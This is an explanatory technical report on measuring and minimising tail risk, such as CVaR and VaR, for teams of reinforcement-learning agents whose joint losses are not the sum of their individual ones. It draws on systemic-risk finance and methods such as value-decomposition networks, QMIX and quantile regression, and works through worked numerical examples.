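# Risk-sensitive objectives for teams of agents when team risk is not the sum of individual risks

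## What is the risk of a team, and why do individual risks not add up to it?

A team of agents is a group of decision-makers that act separately and share one result, such as warehouse robots, generators on one power grid, or several language models working on the same software. Engineers often train such teams by reinforcement learning, in which each agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The total reward from one run is called the return. It varies from run to run because chance affects the surroundings and often the agents' own choices, and training usually aims to raise its average. Most research on several interacting learners considers only that average, according to *Team Variance Optimization of n-Player Stochastic Games with Separately Controlled Chains* (2025), which studies the variance of the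 team's result instead.

A risk-sensitive objective gives extra weight to bad runs, which makes sense when a rare disaster does more harm than good average performance can offset. The mathematics for a single agent is mature, and much of it comes from banking and insurance, where firms have long had to state how much money they might lose. Team risk is harder to assess because the severity of a team's worst runs depends on whether its members have their worst runs at the same time, and testing each member separately can't reveal that.

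### Losses, quantiles and tails

The loss of a run is its return with the sign reversed, so a run with a return of −10 has a loss of 10. The simplest team loss is the sum of the agents' losses.

If we line up the possible losses from smallest to largest and give each a length equal to its probability, the quantile function gives the loss at each point along the line. At 0.5 it gives the median, and at 0.95 it gives a loss that at least 95% of runs do not exceed.

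Value at Risk (VaR) is one point on this line. At tail level α, it is the smallest number x for which the chance of losing more than x is at most α. For α = 5%, that is the quantile function at 0.95. VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how large the losses in the tail are.

Conditional Value at Risk, or CVaR, also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. In symbols it is the quantile function averaged over the stretch from 1 − α to 1:

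CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ quantile(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1.

In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) define the "worst α share" carefully. With α at 5%, if a block of equal outcomes straddles the 5% mark, only the part of the block needed to fill the 5% counts. This detail determines whether the measure works for teams.

In this report, the tail level α is the share of bad outcomes, so a smaller α means more caution. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025), which searches for the chain of AI agents whose combined loss has the smallest VaR, uses α in the same way. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), α is a confidence level, as it is at most banks, so a "95% CVaR" there is a CVaR at tail level 5% here. Acerbi and Tasche also use a small α, but they measure profits rather than losses, so the bad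 outcomes are at the low end. Converting between these conventions is easy, but a reader who mistakes α = 0.05 for a confidence level will average over the worst 95% of runs instead of the worst 5%.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties for a risk measure and calls a measure coherent if it has them all. A loss that is never larger than another must not count as riskier (monotonicity). Adding a guaranteed loss of 3 must add exactly 3 to the risk (translation invariance). Doubling every loss must double the risk (positive homogeneity). The risk of a sum of losses must not exceed the sum of their risks (subadditivity). Subadditivity matters most for a team, because when it holds, a designer who caps every member's risk also caps the team's. CVaR has all four properties. VaR lacks only subadditivity, as *Quantile-based Risk Sharing* (Embrechts,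 Liu and Wang, 2017) points out.

### Three teams with the same members

Take two agents, each of which loses 10 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Fix the tail level at 5%.

One agent alone has a 4% chance of losing 10 and otherwise loses nothing. Its chance of a loss is under 5%, so its VaR is 0. Its worst 5% of runs are the 4% with the loss and another 1% without it, so its CVaR is (4% × 10 + 1% × 0) / 5% = 8. For two such agents, the VaRs sum to 0 and the CVaRs sum to 16.

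The description so far doesn't determine how the two agents' failures are related. The failures might never coincide, be independent, or always coincide, and each agent examined alone would look the same in all three cases.

| How the agents fail | Chance of losing 10 | Chance of losing 20 | Expected team loss | Team VaR | Team CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 8% | 0% | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
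| Independently | 7.68% | 0.16% | 0.8 | 10 | 10.32 |
| Always together | 0% | 4% | 0.8 | 0 | 16 |

If the agents fail independently, both fail with probability 4% × 4% = 0.16%, and exactly one fails with probability 2 × 4% × 96% = 7.68%. The worst 5% of runs therefore consist of the 0.16% of all runs where both fail, at a cost of 20, and another 4.84% where one fails, at a cost of 10. Their average cost is (0.16% × 20 + 4.84% × 10) / 5% = 10.32.

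The team whose agents always fail together is the safest of the three by VaR, and appears to carry no risk. But it loses 20 in one run out of 25, which is 25 times as often as the independent team does. The average is 0.8 in every row, so it doesn't show this difference.

VaR depends on how often losses occur and hardly at all on how large the rarest ones are. Failures that never coincide affect 8% of the runs, which is above the 5% threshold, so they count toward VaR. When the failures coincide, the losses are twice as large but affect only 4% of the runs, so VaR leaves them out. Acerbi and Tasche use the case where failures never coincide, with general numbers, to show that VaR is not subadditive. They note that the case is less academic than it seems, because two risky bonds that never default at the same time would behave this way.

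The failure also depends on setting the tail level at 5%. At a tail level of 1%, each agent has a VaR of 10, and the three teams have VaRs of 10, 10 and 20, which is a sensible ranking. Their CVaRs at that level are 10, 11.6 and 20. As α rises through 4%, a single agent's VaR drops at once from 10 to 0, while its CVaR falls gradually from 10. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR never jumps as α changes. They also show that when α is exactly 4%, the usual estimate of VaR from recorded runs keeps switching between 0 and 10 however many runs there are, whereas the average of the worst 4% of runs converges to the true CVaR.

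The always-together team has comonotonic losses, meaning they rise and fall together. Formally, every agent's loss is a non-decreasing function of the same random quantity. Two delivery vans whose delays both grow with the depth of the snow have comonotonic delays, even if one van is always slower. Agents that all rely on the same hedge have nearly comonotonic losses. Imamura and Kato (2025), in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)*, prove that, for losses with finite averages, VaR is subadditive at every tail level only if the losses are comonotonic, in which case the team's VaR equals the sum of its members' VaRs. Every other team whose losses have finite averages therefore has some tail level at which its VaR exceeds that sum.

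That level may be one that nobody would use. Imamura and Kato show that for normal distributions, and for the wider family of elliptical ones, VaR fails to be subadditive at tail levels above 50% but is subadditive below that if the variances are finite. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) reports a result of Daníelsson and co-authors that VaR is subadditive in the tails of fat-tailed losses, unless the tails are extremely fat. *Asymptotic Diversification of Value-at-Risk with Heterogeneous Tails* (2026) proves a similar limit for mixtures of bounded losses with unbounded ones from the class that contains the normal and exponential distributions. As α shrinks to zero, the ratio of the team's VaR to the sum of the individual VaRs is at most 1 in the limit. These results concern smooth distributions or vanishingly small α. An agent that either completes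 its task or fails it has a discrete loss like the one in the table, and for such losses VaR can fail to be subadditive even at an ordinary level like 5%.

### Why the CVaR of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the CVaRs

In the table, team CVaR never exceeds 16, the sum of the individual values. A theorem guarantees this bound. Embrechts and Wang (2015) wrote *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* after finding that many academics and risk professionals knew the theorem but could not say how to prove it. One of their proofs needs only counting.

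With 100 equally likely runs, CVaR at the 5% level is the average loss over the five worst runs. Over the team's five worst runs, the team's total loss is agent A's loss plus agent B's loss. A's total over those runs cannot be larger than its total over its own five worst runs, and the same is true of B. Adding the two totals and dividing by five shows that the team's CVaR is at most the sum of the agents' individual CVaRs. This holds however the two agents' losses are related.

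In the never-together team, the individual risks add up to more than the team's risk because A's worst five runs are not the same as B's. The team has a loss of 10 in each of eight runs, four due to A and four due to B. Any five of these can serve as its worst five. If three are A's and two are B's, A's average loss over those five runs is 6 and B's is 4, which gives a team average of 10. Over its own worst five runs, each agent averages 8, and the two averages sum to 16.

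A different proof in the same collection starts from a formula that also matters for training:

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) × E[max(L − t, 0)] }.

Here L is the loss and E means the average. One can think of t as a reserve of money. Each unit put aside costs 1, and each unit of loss beyond the reserve costs 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. CVaR is the lowest average cost that any reserve can achieve, and VaR is a reserve that achieves it. For one agent in the example, a reserve of 0 leaves an average overshoot of 0.4 and costs 20 × 0.4 = 8, while a reserve of 10 costs 10, so the CVaR is 8 as before. If A and B each choose their best reserve and pool the two, money left over from one can cover some of the other's excess. The pooled overshoot, and therefore the pooled cost, is never larger than the sum of the separate ones. The team's best reserve costs no more than this pooled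 one, so the team's CVaR is at most the sum of the individual CVaRs. The formula goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev. It replaces sorting outcomes with taking an average, which a learning algorithm can estimate and reduce, and *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (2026) uses it to define the objective of every agent in a network.

If the losses are comonotonic, the runs that are worst for A are also worst for B, so no agent has money left over when another needs it. The quantile function of the team's loss is then the sum of the agents' quantile functions. Averaging over the tail gives a team CVaR equal to the sum of the agents' CVaRs, which is 16 in the example.

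Team CVaR can equal the sum of individual CVaRs without full comonotonicity. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a weaker condition based on tail events. A tail event of an agent is a set of outcomes in which its losses are all at least as large as anywhere outside the set. If the agents share a tail event of probability α, their CVaRs at that level add up exactly, regardless of how their losses are related within it. In the two-agent example, let q be the probability that both agents fail, while each still fails 4% of the time. For q up to 3%, team CVaR is 10 + 200q, so each percentage point of joint failure adds 2. Team CVaR reaches 16 at q = 3% and stays there for larger q. Once three quarters of each agent's failures coincide with the other's, the team therefore gets no benefit from having two separate members. At q = 3%,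 the probability of any failure also falls to 5%, so the team's VaR drops from 10 to 0 just as its CVaR reaches its maximum.

Some theorists take this behaviour as the reason to use CVaR. Wang and Zitikis (2021), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, made "no reward for concentration" one of four axioms and showed that only CVaR satisfies all four. Han and colleagues replaced that axiom with the requirement that, when the individual distributions are fixed, a group that shares its worst event never counts as safer than one that does not. Only CVaR meets this requirement along with three standard conditions. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed replacing VaR at a tail level of 1% with CVaR at 2.5% as the standard measure of market risk.

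Rau-Bredow (2019) criticizes subadditivity in *Bigger is not Always Safer*, arguing that bank mergers can create extra risk, for instance through new contagion when banks have lent to one another. That is a fair point about mergers, but it doesn't refute the inequality, because if merging changes what the parts lose, the merged loss is no longer the sum of the losses measured before. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues raise a stronger objection in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* They show that when a firm sets its reserves by a subadditive rule, the risk of falling short of the reserve can rise after a merger. The independent team is an example at the 1% level. Each agent alone has a CVaR of 10, holds 10 in reserve, and never runs short. Together they have a CVaR of 11.6, and if they hold only that, a double failure leaves 8.4 uncovered. This can happen because a bound on CVaR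 limits the average loss over the tail, not the loss in the single worst run.

### How a team can still come out worse than its members

The theorem implies that team risk cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks if the team's loss is the plain sum of the agents' losses, the risk measure is CVaR, and each individual figure reflects how the agent actually behaves inside the team. If the agents use different tail levels, a general inequality of Embrechts, Liu and Wang implies that the sum of their CVaRs still bounds the team's CVaR at the largest, and so least cautious, of those levels. If a team's risk exceeds this bound, then the measure must be something other than CVaR, the team's loss must grow faster than the sum of the agents' losses, or the individual estimates must leave out what the other agents do.

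For VaR, the obvious example of a different measure, Embrechts and colleagues find a weaker guarantee, in which the tail levels add up along with the losses. If two agents each have a VaR of 0 at the 5% level, the team has a VaR of at most 0 at the 10% level. The never-together team meets this bound because it loses something in only 8% of runs. The guarantee weakens quickly as the team grows. With twenty agents at 5% each, the levels add up to 100%, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Because the agents' VaRs at one level don't bound the team's VaR at that same level, a team can also split one large loss into pieces that each pass an agent's VaR limit.

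Variance, like VaR at 5%, is not subadditive, but unlike VaR it ranks the teams in the example correctly. Each agent has a variance of 3.84, so the two sum to 7.68. The team's variance is 7.36 if the failures never coincide, 7.68 if they are independent and 15.36, twice the sum, if they always coincide.

Papers often define CVaR as the average loss given that the loss is at least VaR. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026), on cooperation between learning agents, gives this definition. It matches the average over the worst α share when losses are continuous, but can differ when losses take only a few values. In the example, a single agent has a VaR of 0. Every run has a loss of at least 0, so the conditional average covers all runs and comes to 0.4 instead of 8. The same definition gives 10 for the never-together team, although the two individual risks add up to only 0.8. Acerbi and Tasche used this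 construction to prove that the conditional version is not subadditive. When agents are trained on tasks with a few possible scores, it is therefore worth checking which definition the code implements.

Of the assumptions, the weakest is often that the team's loss is the sum of the agents' losses. One failed pump may be a nuisance because the other still works, while two failed pumps cause a flood. Suppose the team's loss is the square of the number of failures, so that one failure gives a loss of 1 and two give a loss of 4, and each agent still fails in 4% of runs. Judged alone, each agent has a CVaR of 0.8 at the 5% level, so the two individual CVaRs add up to 1.6. If the agents always fail together, the team loses 4 in 4% of runs, and its CVaR is 4% × 4 / 5% = 3.2. This is double the sum of the individual CVaRs, even though the risk measure is correct and the figures for each agent are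 accurate.

Team CVaR can exceed the sum of the individual CVaRs, 1.6, even when the agents don't always fail together. It is 1 if their failures never coincide and about 1.1 if their failures are independent. If both agents fail together with probability q, team CVaR is 1 + 60q for q up to 3%, so it exceeds 1.6 once joint failures occur in more than 1% of runs, which is a quarter of each agent's failures. The excess grows with team size. Ten agents that always fail together have a team CVaR of 80 under the same rule, while their individual CVaRs sum to 8.

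Individual figures can also be wrong because someone measured the agents with partners unlike those they have in use. *Team Variance Optimization* notes that the agents' joint actions are coupled, so none of them faces a stationary environment. An agent's risk therefore depends on its partners, and it changes when they learn something new or break down. Suppose a tester runs each of the two agents beside a partner that never fails, and records a loss of 10 in 4% of runs. The tester reports a CVaR of 8 for each agent and 16 for the pair. In use, though, a fault in either agent makes the other fail too. If the initial faults are independent, at least one occurs in 7.84% of runs, and the team then loses 20, so its CVaR is 20. Measured inside the team, each agent loses 10 in 7.84% of runs and has a CVaR of 10, and the two figures sum to the team's CVaR.

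## Which quantity should a risk-averse team minimise?

A team must be trained to minimise a single number, and there are several to choose from. In this example, the team has two agents with different weaknesses, and the tail level is 5%. Agent A loses 10 with probability 4%, like each agent in the earlier example, so its CVaR alone is 8. Agent B loses 6 with probability 10%, so it loses 6 in all of its worst 5% of runs, and its CVaR is 6. In one version of the team, the two agents fail independently. In the other, B fails whenever A does, but still fails in 10% of runs overall.

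The table compares four possible objectives. L_A and L_B are the agents' losses in one run, and g is a team loss that grows faster than their sum. Here g is the sum plus an extra 20 if both agents fail.

| Objective | Formula | Independent failures | B fails whenever A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of individual CVaRs | CVaR(L_A) + CVaR(L_B) | 14 | 14 |
| Worst individual CVaR | max{CVaR(L_A), CVaR(L_B)} | 8 | 8 |
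| CVaR of summed losses | CVaR(L_A + L_B) | 9.68 | 14 |
| CVaR of a faster-growing loss | CVaR(g(L_A, L_B)) | 11.28 | 30 |

Joint failures are ten times as common in the second version, 4% of runs instead of 0.4%, but the first two objectives have the same values in both versions. Suppose the failures coincide because both agents rely on one map, and that giving A its own map would make the failures independent but raise A's failure rate from 4% to 5%. The sum of individual CVaRs would rise from 14 to 16 and the worst individual CVaR from 8 to 10, so a team minimising either would learn to keep the shared map. The CVaR of summed losses would fall from 14 to 10.6, and the last objective from 30 to 12.6.

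The sum of individual CVaRs is still useful when nobody knows how failures coincide. Tasche (2002) points out in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* that it is the lowest upper bound on team CVaR that the individual distributions alone can give, because comonotonic losses reach it. Minimising the sum therefore minimises team CVaR under the worst possible dependence between losses. If the agents can divide the total loss among themselves in any way they like, a theorem of Embrechts and colleagues implies that the lowest sum of individual CVaRs over all such divisions equals team CVaR. Banks within one holding company may come close to sharing losses this freely, but robots can't transfer physical damage to one another.

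Minimising the worst individual CVaR suits a team in which each agent serves a different person, who bears that agent's losses. Improving any agent but the worst-off does not lower this quantity, and B's CVaR could rise from 6 to 8 without affecting it.

None of the four objectives counts losses in ordinary runs. If A had its own map but failed in 30% of runs, the CVaR of summed losses would be 13.6, still below the shared-map team's 14, although the average loss would rise from 1 to 3.6. A designer who cares about both the average loss and the CVaR can minimise a weighted sum of the two.

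### Combining the losses before measuring the risk

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, economists and mathematicians worked on the same problem under the name systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails. *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk* (Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi, 2013) splits the measurement into two steps. An aggregation function combines the members' losses in each scenario into a single number, and an ordinary risk measure such as CVaR then summarises those numbers across scenarios. The last two rows of the table have this form.

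Chen and colleagues prove that every measure satisfying their axioms splits in this way. The main new axiom, consistency, requires that if a regulator would prefer one economy's losses to another's in every scenario, taking each scenario as certain, the measure must not rate the preferred economy as riskier overall.

One criticism of the plain sum as an aggregation function is that it lets one firm's profit cancel another's loss, even when nobody can move money between them. Adding up only the losses removes that problem. Neither sum depends on how a given total loss is spread across firms, so one firm losing 100 counts the same as a hundred firms losing 1 each.

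An aggregation function can also contain a model of how the system works. In one of their examples, the losses are reductions in the capacity of network links, and the system's loss is the smallest decrease in total flow that keeps every link within its reduced capacity. In another, a firm that runs short pays its creditors less, which increases their losses. Moallemi says in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling systemic risk* that the framework applies to any system where the collective behaviour of agents creates the risk, and the article gives an electrical grid as an example.

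The axioms require that doubling every loss doubles the aggregate, and that the aggregate for a half-and-half mixture of two sets of losses is no greater than the average of their aggregates. Together these conditions imply that the aggregate loss when A and B both fail is at most the sum of the aggregates when each fails alone. The aggregate therefore cannot include the extra 20 in the table, or the extra loss from the flood when both pumps fail. Chen and colleagues note that the two-step structure still holds if we drop either condition but keep the consistency axiom. Without the doubling rule, for example, the team loss can be the square of the number of failures.

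### Adding reserves to each member first

A reserve is anything that absorbs a loss, such as a bank's capital or a robot's spare battery. Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber (2015), in *Measures of Systemic Risk*, distinguish between adding reserves after combining the losses and adding them before. With Λ for the aggregation function and k for reserves, the two requirements are:

- after: the smallest k for which Λ(L) − k is acceptable;
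- before: the smallest k₁ + … + kₙ for which Λ(L₁ − k₁, …, Lₙ − kₙ) is acceptable.

They describe the first as the cost of a bail-out and the second as the cost of prevention. The two are equal for a plain sum that lets one member's spare reserve cover another's loss, but otherwise they can differ widely.

In the team where B fails whenever A does, with the extra loss of 20, the team's CVaR is 30. If the designer accepts a CVaR of at most 6, reserves added afterwards must total 24. Smaller reserves are enough if the agents receive them beforehand and the extra 20 applies only when both still have an uncovered loss. A reserve of 10 for A and none for B is enough, because only B's loss of 6 remains. A reserve of 2.5 for A and 6 for B, 8.5 in total, is also enough, because it leaves A with an uncovered loss of 7.5 in 4% of runs, which gives a CVaR of 6. Both totals are below 24 because fully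 covering either agent's loss prevents the extra loss of 20.

Feinstein and colleagues define systemic risk as the set of all acceptable reserve combinations. To pick one, someone must set a price for each member's reserves. In the example, the combination that favours A becomes cheaper if a unit of B's reserve costs more than 1.25 times a unit of A's. *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015) instead minimises the total reserve and suggests ranking institutions by their shares of it. Such a ranking can be fragile, since B ranks as riskier at equal prices but A ranks as riskier once the price ratio passes 1.25. Feinstein and colleagues warn that rules yielding a single allocation may charge some members inappropriately.

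The set is also harder to compute than a single number. According to *Systemic values-at-risk and their sample-average approximations* (2024), the usual method is to solve an optimisation problem with several objectives. A learning algorithm needs one objective, so the set seems more useful for deciding where to place backups than for training the agents.

### Measuring one member's part in a crisis

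Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, measure how much riskier the system is when one institution is in trouble. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system given that the institution is in a particular state. ΔCoVaR is the CoVaR when the institution's loss is at its own VaR, minus the CoVaR when its loss is at its median.

B's VaR at the 5% level is 6 and its median loss is 0. If failures are independent, the team's VaR is 6 when B has failed and 0 when it has not, so B's ΔCoVaR is 6. If B instead fails in every run where A fails, A fails in 40% of the runs where B fails, and B's ΔCoVaR rises to 16. ΔCoVaR therefore reflects the overlap between their failures, which B's own loss distribution does not show. But A's ΔCoVaR is 0 in both cases because its VaR and median loss are both 0, even though A causes the largest individual losses. Like VaR, CoVaR misses failures rarer than the tail level.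 Adrian and Brunnermeier also describe a version based on expected shortfall, but conditioning on A's VaR would still miss A's failures.

ΔCoVaR is useful for teams of near-identical agents because, if a large institution splits into many small clones, each clone keeps the original's ΔCoVaR in percentage terms. One clone may be harmless on its own, but its distress signals that the others are in distress too. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such institutions "systemic as a herd".

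They also stress that ΔCoVaR is a statistical association. It can't separate damage one institution does to others from damage a common shock does to all of them. They advise against using it as an explicit regulatory target or a guide for taxes, and the same objection applies to using it as a training objective.

*Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) reverses CoVaR's condition and defines a bank's marginal expected shortfall (MES) as its average loss on the system's worst days, typically the worst 5%. MES uses the same set of bad days for every bank, whereas CoVaR uses a different set for each.

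Their evidence favours measuring a member's losses on the system's bad days (its marginal expected shortfall, or MES) instead of on its own bad days. In early 2009, US regulators estimated how much extra capital the largest banks would need if the economy got worse. Among the tested banks, this shortfall, as a share of core capital, had a correlation of about 0.60 with MES and 0.32 with leverage, the ratio of assets to equity. Across their tests, volatility and the average loss in a bank's own tail explained little. The stress-test comparison is weak evidence that MES gives early warning, because it used MES figures from April 2008 to March 2009, when the crisis was already under way. Earlier data are more encouraging, since in June 2007 Bear Stearns, the first major firm to effectively fail, had the third-highest MES and the highest leverage among large US financial firms.

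### Charging each agent for its share of team CVaR

MES also solves the problem of dividing a team's risk among its agents. If a team minimises the CVaR of its summed losses but its agents learn separately, each agent needs its own penalty, and the penalties should add up to the team's CVaR. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) describes a solution called the Euler allocation, named after a theorem of Leonhard Euler.

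Give each agent's loss an adjustable weight and write the team's risk as a function of the weights:

f(u, v) = CVaR(u × L_A + v × L_B).

The actual team has u = v = 1. Multiplying both weights by t multiplies every loss by t, and therefore the CVaR too, so f(t, t) = t × f(1, 1). Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives

∂f/∂u + ∂f/∂v = f(1, 1).

The two derivatives add up to the team's CVaR, and each becomes one agent's charge. A's charge is its average loss in the worst 5% of the team's runs. This is because a tiny change in A's weight normally leaves the same runs in the worst 5%, and changes the team's average loss in those runs in proportion to A's average loss in them.

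If the agents fail independently, the worst 5% of runs consists of the 0.4% where both fail, the 3.6% where only A fails, and another 1% where only B fails. A loses 10 in the first two groups, so its charge is 4% × 10 / 5% = 8. B loses 6 in the first and last groups, so its charge is 1.4% × 6 / 5% = 1.68. The two charges sum to 9.68.

If B fails whenever A does, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of 4% where both fail and 1% where only B fails. A's charge is still 8. B now loses 6 in all of these outcomes, so its charge is 6 and the total is 14. B's charge has more than tripled even though its own loss distribution hasn't changed.

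Whether B should bear the increase depends on why the failures coincide. If A's breakdown causes B to fail, the Euler charge assigns B losses that A started. Recording each loss against the agent whose fault started it splits the same total differently. A then has a loss of 16 in 4% of runs, and B has a loss of 6 in the 6% of runs where it fails by itself, so the charges become 12.8 for A and 1.2 for B. The charges always add up to the total, but someone has to decide which losses belong to which agent before calculating them.

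A more obvious method compares the team's risk with and without each agent. Removing A lowers the independent team's CVaR from 9.68 to 6, a difference of 3.68, and removing B lowers it to 8, a difference of 1.68. These differences sum to only 5.36, less than the team's CVaR of 9.68. Tasche shows that they never sum to more than the team's risk if the risk measure is smooth, subadditive and scales with losses. Under the same conditions, an agent's Euler contribution never exceeds its stand-alone risk, which here is its CVaR.

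The Euler charges are also the only ones that always indicate correctly whether giving an agent slightly more weight would improve the team's ratio of average return to risk. It would if the agent earns more per unit of charge than the team earns per unit of risk. This test applies only to small changes, because a large change can alter which runs are the worst, and the charges then need recalculating.

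Ties can make the charges ambiguous. In the earlier team whose agents never fail together, A's charge can be anything from 2 to 8, depending on which of the equally bad runs count as the worst 5%, and B's charge is the rest of the team's 10. Chen and colleagues prove that a valid division always exists for the measures that meet their axioms, but leave open how to choose when there are several. Ties are usually not a problem when losses vary smoothly, but may often be one when agents simply succeed or fail.

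The charges no longer add up to the team's risk when the team's loss does not scale in proportion to the agents' losses. If the team's loss is the square of the agents' total loss, doubling the agents' losses quadruples the risk, and the derivatives sum to twice the team's CVaR. Aumann–Shapley charges correct this by averaging each derivative as all the agents' losses grow together from zero to full size, which halves the charges here. *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations* (2021) shows that these charges add up to the total risk for differentiable systemic risk measures.

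### Who decides how fast the team's loss grows?

Someone has to decide how much worse it is for ten agents to fail in one run than for one to fail in each of ten runs, because the agents' own loss records do not determine this. Suppose a designer sets the team loss to k^s, where k is the number of failed agents. With s = 1, one run with ten failures counts the same as ten runs with one failure each. With s = 2 it counts as much as 100 single-failure runs, and with s = 3 as much as 1,000. The exponent determines how many small failures the designer would accept to avoid one large one. CVaR then adds further weight to bad runs. Whoever is accountable for the damage should choose the exponent, and engineers should supply the facts about how the damage arises.

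Acharya and colleagues derive the growth from harm outside the team. In their model, bank losses harm the wider economy only when the banks' combined capital falls below a fixed fraction of their assets, and the harm grows in proportion to the shortfall. They contrast Barings, which failed in 1995 without disrupting the financial system, with Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008 when the whole system was short of capital. If the two agents' surroundings can absorb a total loss of 10, one agent failing alone does no outside harm, while a joint failure does harm of 6. The CVaR of that harm is 0.48 if the agents fail independently and 4.8 if B fails whenever A does. People can investigate the threshold and the slope, so these are easier to defend than an exponent chosen because it seemed cautious enough.

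A plain sum has several advantages when no such information exists. It uses losses that the agents already record, it keeps the guarantee that individual CVaRs cap team CVaR, and its Euler charges add up without correction. It also penalises coincidence, as the rise from 9.68 to 14 shows, and it depends less on the rarest events. In the independent team, joint failures occur in about 4 of every 1,000 runs. They supply 13% of the CVaR of summed losses, but 26% if each adds an extra loss of 20, so errors in counting them matter more when that loss is included. The sum is also correct for separable damage, such as parcels that different vans deliver late.

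The CVaR of summed losses is the wrong objective when joint failure is known to cause additional damage, and using a smaller tail level does not fix this. At a tail level of 0.4%, the CVaR is 16 in both versions of the two-agent team, because joint failures make up all of the worst 0.4% of outcomes in each. It therefore does not reflect the tenfold difference in how often joint failures happen. A designer who knows that two failed pumps flood the building should include the flood damage in the team's loss and choose the tail level separately.

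## How is a team's return distribution divided among agents that act separately?

Euler allocation requires a record of each agent's loss in each run. Many teams have no such record because they receive a single reward for their joint actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model of this situation, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step of a Dec-POMDP, every agent sees only part of its surroundings, all the agents act at the same time, and the team receives one shared reward.

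Engineers often train a team of agents in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use information that the agents will lack after training, such as the full state of the world or what the other agents see. Once trained, each agent acts only on its own history of observations and actions. Amato traces this arrangement, called centralised training for decentralised execution, to 1950s research on team decisions.

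Two simpler approaches tend to work badly. A single controller that chooses for everyone faces too many combinations, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. An agent that learns alone from the team's reward can't tell whether its own action or a teammate's unseen action earned it. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) tried both in two-player maze games in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Central control could produce a "lazy agent", which learned to do very little because, once its teammate had learned something useful, its own experiments only lowered the team's reward.

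### One score per agent

Their alternative was value factorization. Many learning methods estimate an action value Q, the average return to expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) write the team's action value as a sum with one term per agent:

Q_team(h, u) = Q₁(h₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, uₙ).

Here hᵢ is agent i's history and uᵢ is its action. After each step, the algorithm compares the sum with the team's reward plus the estimated value of the next step, and adjusts all the terms to narrow the gap. No agent needs its own reward. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest score. The other terms don't depend on that action, so the separate choices also maximise the sum. For the ten agents above, this means computing 50 scores instead of ten million. In the maze games, VDN did much better than central control or independent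 learning.

But a sum can't represent every team's payoffs. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) tests VDN on the payoffs below, where each agent plays X or Y. VDN's learned estimates are in brackets.

| | B plays X | B plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays X** | 0 (−1.87) | 1 (2.31) |
| **A plays Y** | 1 (2.33) | 8 (6.51) |

Switching from X to Y gains 1 if the partner plays X and 7 if the partner plays Y. VDN can represent this gain with only one number per agent, and it learned about 4.2. Both agents still correctly choose Y. But agent A first had to choose between this table and another that paid 7 whatever the agents did. VDN estimated the best payoff in this table at 6.51 instead of 8, so agent A chose the table that paid 7.

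QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network that can combine the scores in more complicated ways but can't have negative weights. Raising one agent's score therefore never lowers the team's value, and each agent's best action is still part of the best joint action. QMIX learned all four payoffs correctly and obtained the payoff of 8.

*QTRAN* (2019) named the requirement that both methods meet Individual-Global-Max (IGM):

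argmax Q_team(h, u) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, uₙ)),

where "argmax" means the action with the highest value. IGM demands less than QMIX's design does. Suppose the team gets 8 if both agents play X, 7 if both play Y, and 0 otherwise. A's better action now depends on B's, so QMIX cannot represent these payoffs, but any scores that put X above Y for both agents satisfy IGM. IGM is out of reach when an agent lacks information it needs. If A has to match a coin that only B can see, no score based on A's own history will pick the right action both times. And IGM only makes the agents' choices agree with the estimated team value, which can itself be wrong, as it was when VDN missed the 8.

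### Storing a distribution as quantiles

The methods so far estimate only average returns, while distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) store the distribution as N numbers, each with probability 1/N. With N = 20, each number represents a 5% slice of the outcomes, and the algorithm tries to match it to the quantile at the middle of that slice (2.5%, 7.5% and so on up to 97.5%).

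The algorithm finds these quantiles by minimising a penalty called the quantile regression loss. For a quantile level p, an estimate θ and an observed outcome z,

penalty = p × (z − θ) if z ≥ θ, and (1 − p) × (θ − z) if z < θ.

At p = 0.95, the penalty per unit of error is 19 times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high. Each outcome above the estimate pushes it up with strength 0.95, and each outcome below pushes it down with strength 0.05, so the pushes balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the estimate.

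The earlier team, whose two agents fail independently, loses 10 in 7.68% of runs and 20 in 0.16%. If the estimate is between 0 and 10, 7.84% of runs lose more than the estimate, and the average push is 0.0784 × 0.95 − 0.9216 × 0.05, or about +0.028. If the estimate is between 10 and 20, the average push is about −0.048. The estimate therefore settles at 10, the team's VaR.

The algorithm updates after each step, without waiting for a run to end. It takes the N numbers stored for the next situation, discounts them for delay, adds the reward just received, and treats the results as observed outcomes. It then adjusts each number stored for the previous situation according to that number's own penalty. Dabney and colleagues' agents choose the action whose N numbers have the highest average, so they are not risk-averse.

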